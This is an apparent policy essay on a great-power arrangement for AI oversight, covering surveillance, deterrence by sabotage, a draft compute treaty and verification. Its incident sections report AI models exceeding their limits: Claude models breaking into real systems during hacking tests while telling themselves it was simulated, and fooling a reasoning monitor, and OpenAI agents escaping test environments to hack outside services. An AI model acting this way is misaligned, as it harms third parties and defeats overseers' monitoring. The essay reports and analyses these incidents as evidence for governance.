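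The amount of surveillance depends on how easy mass destruction becomes. In Bostrom's extreme case, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Tracking computer chips and screening DNA orders are far less intrusive. But each time someone got around those controls, the sponsors would have a reason to watch people more closely, using AI that no outside inspector had examined.

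Two rival powers are safer than one world government in that each can expose and resist the other's attempts to dominate the world, but their rivalry protects much less against repression at home. If the sponsors agree to leave each other's AI alone, neither is likely to object when the other uses it against its own citizens. The oversight regime would also weaken the people and countries that might resist, by denying them the most capable models, including open-weight ones that no government can switch off.

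Both governments already have powerful AI and could abuse it without any agreement, as defenders of the regime can fairly point out. The agreement adds to the danger mainly by removing alternatives and giving surveillance a respectable purpose. How much it adds is uncertain. The model handles this danger badly because a government can tighten its control over decades without any one year looking like the catastrophe, whereas a terrorist attack happens on a particular day. Power that nobody can remove would also outlast the danger that justified it, so a low yearly chance is less reassuring here than it is for attacks from which the world could recover.

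Stronger policing could also increase the risk of war. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on effective governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations. He thinks better domestic surveillance is at least as likely to worsen this danger as to reduce it, unless states have a reliable way to settle their disputes.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

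In 2026 the two leading American companies gave unusually detailed accounts of their models' misbehaviour, which makes it possible to test the claim that danger arises at the frontier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

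All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped once it detected that the internet connection was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

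Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after restarting the Mythos 5 run from various points and editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly.

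This is a serious failure, but it is far from an AI system pursuing plans of its own. Each model worked alone, kept to the task of solving its exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. Some tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. A sceptic could reasonably say that the models carried out the break-in the company had asked for, but against the wrong target. That argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which carried on in the experiments as the signs of a real target grew stronger.

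Anthropic's findings about its safeguards matter more for the sponsors' share of the risk. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A new type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' lower rate is encouraging, though Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results apply to the real world.

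Better isolation from the internet would have prevented these four incidents, as Anthropic says, but it would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is investigating the four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and a condominium would not require anyone to do so.

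### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in three months. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI had not anticipated these failures in its tests and found them only when staff used the model internally. It suspended access, designed new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use.

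The first pause became public on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking skills. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Meanwhile it isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being watched.

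On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training on search tasks found a gap in the company's network controls and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped that run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the new arrangements, including a system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

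OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but its behaviour "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said, as quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company had to weigh the extra persistence against unauthorised actions. Beaumont also reports Altman's warning that companies lack adequate safeguards for the most capable systems.

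These pauses show that a company can notice a problem and stop expensive work without an international inspector, which supports the view that sponsors have their own reasons to be careful. But OpenAI stopped only after the models had escaped its controls, and one of its safety arguments rested on a false assumption. A more capable system might do lasting damage before anyone stopped it.

The American government's reaction also supports the worry about racing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. Trump replied that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. This looks more like Bostrom's Type 2a than Type 0, because the people building the systems know about the danger and rivalry makes it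 hard to slow down.

Outsiders know much less about Chinese laboratories or about military programs in either country. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also involved in an incident, so the problem is not only American. A long list of American incidents may reflect American openness more than greater danger. A rule that punished disclosure would reduce the number of reported incidents without making anyone safer.

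### Misuse against loss of control

Some of the most direct evidence about the outsiders' share of the risk comes from companies that monitor their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. People are already trying to use frontier models in the ways that a condominium would try to stop. But the report covers only attempts that Anthropic caught on models it hosts, so it provides little evidence about attackers who escaped notice or used downloaded models. A fraud case is also weak evidence about the chance of a pandemic.

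Counting incidents on each side cannot show how much of the risk comes from the sponsors' own programs, because none of the incidents was a catastrophe and the two kinds of record differ so much. The laboratory incidents should change a reader's estimate only modestly. Suppose a reader thinks the sponsors' share is equally likely to be large or small. If there was a 90% chance of incidents like these with a large share and a 60% chance with a small one, the probability that the share is large rises from 50% to 60%. Incidents with no plausible innocent explanation, such as models hiding their actions from their developers to pursue their own goals, would justify a much bigger change.

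Expert estimates tend to rate loss of control as the greater risk, but they are weak evidence too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI that does not share human values, and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Barnett and Scher also considered loss of control harder to prevent than misuse. If outsiders caused all of Ord's pandemic risk and the regime's sponsors caused all of his AI risk, outsiders would account for a quarter of the combined risk. A regime that prevented 80% of the risk from outsiders would then remove a fifth of the total.

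That calculation probably understates what a condominium could do, because outsiders could also lose control of an AI system, and because Ord counts only catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential, which leaves out an attack that killed ten million people. But some pandemic risk comes from governments and laboratory accidents that the regime would not prevent. Ord's figures are also one person's judgement, made before any of the systems described here existed.

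Surveys include more people but are not much more reliable. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%. It was 10% when the question specified that the cause was people failing to control advanced AI, although one cause cannot be more likely than all causes combined. Because the answers doubled with the wording, they cannot be used to determine whether the sponsors' share is 1% or 0.5% a year. They also do not indicate which country's program would fail.

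## How the leading powers' exemption could be narrowed

Controls on outsiders would do little to prevent an accident or abuse in a sponsor's own program, or a war between the sponsors. Each sponsor could restrain the other by threatening to wreck its most dangerous projects. The two could also sign a treaty that binds them along with everyone else, or they could begin by inspecting outsiders and later accept the same inspections themselves.

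### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack first and survive the retaliation. If the United States started a crash program to build superintelligence and lost control of the result, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If the United States kept control, it might be able to dictate terms to China. Either outcome gives Beijing a reason to sabotage the program before it finishes. Washington would reason the same way about a Chinese program, and if both governments expect sabotage, neither starts one.

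An attacker could begin by spying and then turn to covert sabotage, for example by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim might never be sure anyone had attacked it. If covert methods failed, the attacker could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles.

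The threat deters only governments that weigh the consequences. Terrorists may not, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep chips and dangerous models away from them. The controls on outsiders also support the standoff between the leading powers, because two powers can monitor each other more easily than they can monitor thirty.

Sabotage is a much weaker threat than nuclear retaliation, however, because it destroys a project and not a country. Let $V$ be what a government expects to gain by winning dominance, $M$ what it loses if its rival sabotages the project, and $s$ the chance that the sabotage works in time. The government does better to hold back only if

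$$s \ge \frac{V}{V+M}.$$

If $V$ is 100 and $M$ is 20, the sabotage needs an 83% chance of working. If $M$ is 10,000, as it might be in a nuclear war, a 1% chance is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rival could also threaten assets unrelated to AI. That would raise $M$ but also make a wider war more likely.

To be that reliable, the saboteur has to find the project early. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, because at most companies one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would let a spy in. That may be true now, but a government that feared sabotage would move the work to isolated networks and keep spare copies of the model's weights, so it could resume the work on other chips after an attack.

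The two powers also have not agreed on what would justify an attack. AI progress is harder to identify than a missile launch because it is gradual and happens in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. The most natural threshold is the point at which AI systems take over AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that this has begun across the industry and has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a laboratory in response, though this is weak evidence that none has, because covert sabotage would leave little trace. But a threat can hardly deter a government that has never heard it, and neither power has made its readiness to attack common knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues want.

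A government might also try to hide or bury the project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The owner would struggle to cool it or add chips later, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They also want the powers to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 not to build large defences against each other's missiles. These are good arguments against one giant bunker, but they are less convincing against a program spread over a dozen ordinary-looking data centres.

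The most serious objection is that the standoff could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by putting data centres far from cities, and by improving cyberattacks so that states don't need to use missiles. But the best tools for cyberattacks are frontier models, so each power would have another reason to keep improving its models' hacking skills.

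Even if the standoff worked, it would cover only part of what the exemption leaves unchecked. It might stop a dash for superintelligence. It would probably not have stopped the tests during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, since Beijing would hardly risk a war over routine testing. Nor would it stop a sponsor from using AI against its own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues do expect the threat of sabotage to give each power the leverage to demand inspections of the other's data centres, which would let it tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. If both sides accepted such inspections, they would have the beginning of a treaty.

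### A treaty that binds the sponsors

The most detailed draft of such a treaty is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition that the United States and China would lead through a two-member Executive Council, which could admit other states with enough power or enough leverage over AI development. The sponsors would still be in charge, as in a condominium, but they would obey the same limits as everyone else.

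The draft's main limit is on the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |

The draft's limits would ban training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 today, which took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about $5\times10^{24}$. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be fatal.

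To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring into them.

The 16-chip rule protects the upper limit much better than the lower one. In practice an H100 does about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which gives investigators plenty of time. They would reach the lower limit of $10^{22}$ in about a week, so a small group could break it without much trouble. A data centre at the American threshold for remote access, roughly 2,500 H100s, could reach the upper limit in under five days.

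The draft would also restrict research, because better methods make any limit on computing obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a run of about $1.2\times10^{22}$ FLOP would in four years produce what $10^{24}$ produces now. Monitoring would eventually have to reach home computers. A single invention can also cut the computing needed suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven, or around two years of progress at the usual rate. The ban would cover work toward more capable general systems and work that would make chips harder to monitor, but not specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

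The draft does not require every country to join, but Scher and colleagues insist that the halt has to hold everywhere. A pause by the United States alone might last only six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country did. They think the two powers could bring in nearly everyone else with security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, and could stop the rest from building anything dangerous. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would try diplomacy and sanctions first and could then disrupt the project.

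This argument is more convincing for a treaty that binds its sponsors than for one that exempts them, since the sponsors would be giving up what they asked others to give up. But the chip-making countries would still have strong bargaining power, and would probably ask for seats on the council.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and because each side would cheat without verification or force. The draft treaty addresses cheating fairly well, since it includes inspectors, intelligence gathering and penalties, but it does less to address military demand. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to give up these capabilities once they understand that the alternative may be a 10% chance of human extinction, but concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree. They also concede that the treaty would give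 up the American lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections and create openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power much more.

The halt would end only when its members thought AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they propose stages that begin with confidence-building and openness between the powers. The September incident channel is a step of that kind.

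### What followed the 1968 treaty

In the nuclear case, rivals that cooperated to restrict other states later agreed to limit themselves. On 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting their own missiles. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start until November 1969. In 1972 they produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

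The freeze did not stop the arms race. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile, and the world's stockpile grew until 1986. The superpowers first agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles in 1987 and did not sign a treaty to cut their long-range arsenals until 1991.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably affected little more than the timing of these limits. The superpowers had already restricted themselves before they agreed to restrict others, by banning their own nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. By the late 1960s both also had enough missiles that some would survive an attack, and satellites that could count the other side's launchers. The treaty may have helped by settling the question of German nuclear weapons, giving the two governments practice in negotiating together, and including a promise to negotiate over their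 own arsenals.

International nuclear inspectors monitored other states but never went on to inspect the superpowers that sponsored the inspections, apart from a few civilian plants that the superpowers volunteered. When the superpowers agreed to inspections of each other's missile bases under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they used their own inspectors.

The superpowers took 19 years to get from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to their first agreement to destroy missiles. Even if AI oversight followed the same course, the delay would be dangerous. If the sponsors' programs and conflicts carried a 1.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, as in the middle case of the risk model, the chance of a catastrophe over 19 years would be about 25%.

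### The danger of proving compliance

The delay has a cause that also applies to AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals have seldom agreed to limit arms, even though both would gain. Two rivals with a hundred missiles each, for example, are no better off than they would be with ten each, and they have spent far more. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that a limit needs monitoring, and monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where and how to attack. If weaker inspections would miss cheating and stronger ones would expose the state to attack, no agreement is possible, even if both governments sincerely want one.

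The 1963 test ban fits this account. The superpowers banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow, which suspected spying, would accept no more than three. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because what they learned could help the United States attack the regime.

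A made-up example shows how the need to detect cheating interacts with the need to protect secrets. Suppose keeping a deal is worth 20 to each sponsor. Compared with keeping the deal, a sponsor that cheats gains 40 if undetected and loses 60 if caught, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 40%. Each inspection has some chance of finding a violation, but it also exposes secrets.

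| Chance that one inspection finds a violation | Inspections needed | Secrets lost per inspection | Total loss | Is the deal worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| 5% | 10 | 3 | 30 | No |
| 5% | 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| 1% | 51 | 1 | 51 | No |

Until recently, a limit on frontier programs stood roughly in the second row. An American inspector who could read all of a Chinese laboratory's code would learn how to copy its model, and perhaps how to sabotage it. Recent work on verification could move the sponsors to the third row. Scher's 2026 catalogue describes an AI system that would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only whether they broke the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested something similar for data centres, reasoning that a person cannot forget what they have seen. Inspectors could also be stationed on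 site, as American nuclear inspectors have been at every power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests having several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way, so that more people would have to lie to hide a secret project.

Scher acknowledges difficulties with this approach. Outsiders have to be sure that the review happens every time and that nobody has tricked the reviewing system, which might also sabotage the verification. Beijing would not let an American model read its laboratories' code, and Washington would not trust a Chinese one. The two governments might build a reviewer together and run it on a computer that neither could connect to an outside network.

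Nuclear history suggests that good inspection equipment may not be enough. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. The two governments never put them into regular use.

Secret projects could push the sponsors into the fourth row. Small experiments are almost impossible to find, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research before long. Such systems are easy to copy and harder to spot than human researchers, and the smaller ones could run on ordinary computers. But governments could monitor them more closely than people without raising the same legal objections. Large training runs remain much easier to find, because they need data centres full of chips. Treaties from the 1972 agreements to New START let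 each side watch the other with its own satellites and forbade interference with those satellites, and a treaty on AI could apply the same rules to monitoring data centres.

The first limits the sponsors could check on each other would therefore probably be caps on large runs. After the 1972 freeze capped launchers, the superpowers put more warheads on each one, and AI companies would similarly respond to a cap on computing by looking for better methods. The cap would still slow them down, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale.

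Cooperation against outsiders could help narrow the exemption. Inspectors who counted chips in the United Arab Emirates, for example, would find out which instruments worked and whether any of them leaked secrets. Each sponsor could then try the same instruments on one of its own commercial data centres. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists similarly measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the superpowers brought into force a limit on underground tests that they had signed in 1974. On Coe and Vaynman's account, this kind of work matters more than goodwill because it makes proof of compliance less dangerous. A joint agency would have to plan for it from the start, though, since the nuclear agency's experience with outsiders did not spread to the sponsors by itself.

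### The September 2026 call to slow down

Pressure to narrow the exemption has also come from inside the American laboratories. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him because a swarm of agents cooperated in attacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea by that evening.

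Amodei wants training to continue. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would check how the companies train their models as well as the finished products, so their checks would reach further into a sponsor's programs than anything the two governments have agreed to.

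The plan depends on China more than the order of its steps suggests. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he also says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months in 2025, and Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months. By these estimates, democracies could gain only about half a year by themselves, though they might gain a little more if Chinese companies, which learn from American models, slowed down too.

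*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The last two columns of the table assess how each agreement would affect the exemption.

| Agreement, from easiest to hardest | Effect on the exemption | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Very little | For public models, only to ask them questions; for secret state work, much more |
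| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Opens finished products, but not models for internal use | Access to each model before release |
| Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself | Reaches into the laboratories' research | Code, experiments and computing records |
| Slow or pause AI development generally | Largely ends it for frontier work | All of that, and a way to find secret projects |

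Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side with hundreds, enough to deter the other. Whether a speed limit would also preserve deterrence depends on whether a small lead in self-improving AI stays small. If the lead grows quickly, a sponsor that cheated slightly could end up far ahead, and both sponsors would want much stronger proof of compliance.

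Neither government took up the idea. Trump said the warnings were exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Congress was divided and did not act, Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). In Beijing, Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had made it easy for China to object, since his essay asked for its cooperation but also described a Chinese lead as a danger to American security.

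The US government chose to let the companies police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks frontier companies for four layers of control: monitoring their models during training and use, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an independent auditor, and making a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements. It says that laws might eventually make sense, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

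The accord could still be useful, because a later treaty would need auditors who know how frontier laboratories work. But each company chooses what to show them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that independent audits will remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settle and publish their measures. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everyone. Outsiders make the same complaint about a great-power condominium, and having an international body employ the auditors would partly address it.

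*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and pace frontier development generally. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps toward the rest. He welcomes the incident channel with China but wants to keep American export controls, which Chinese officials resent. The law he outlines would narrow the exemption only for the United States, and by his own reasoning it could not slow American companies by more than their lead.

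China's advisers show little interest in slowing AI research. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that rules should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. That position would rule out a speed limit or a pause. It leaves room for a ban on particular uses, and perhaps for testing models before release, which would allow inspection of the leading powers' finished products but not their research.
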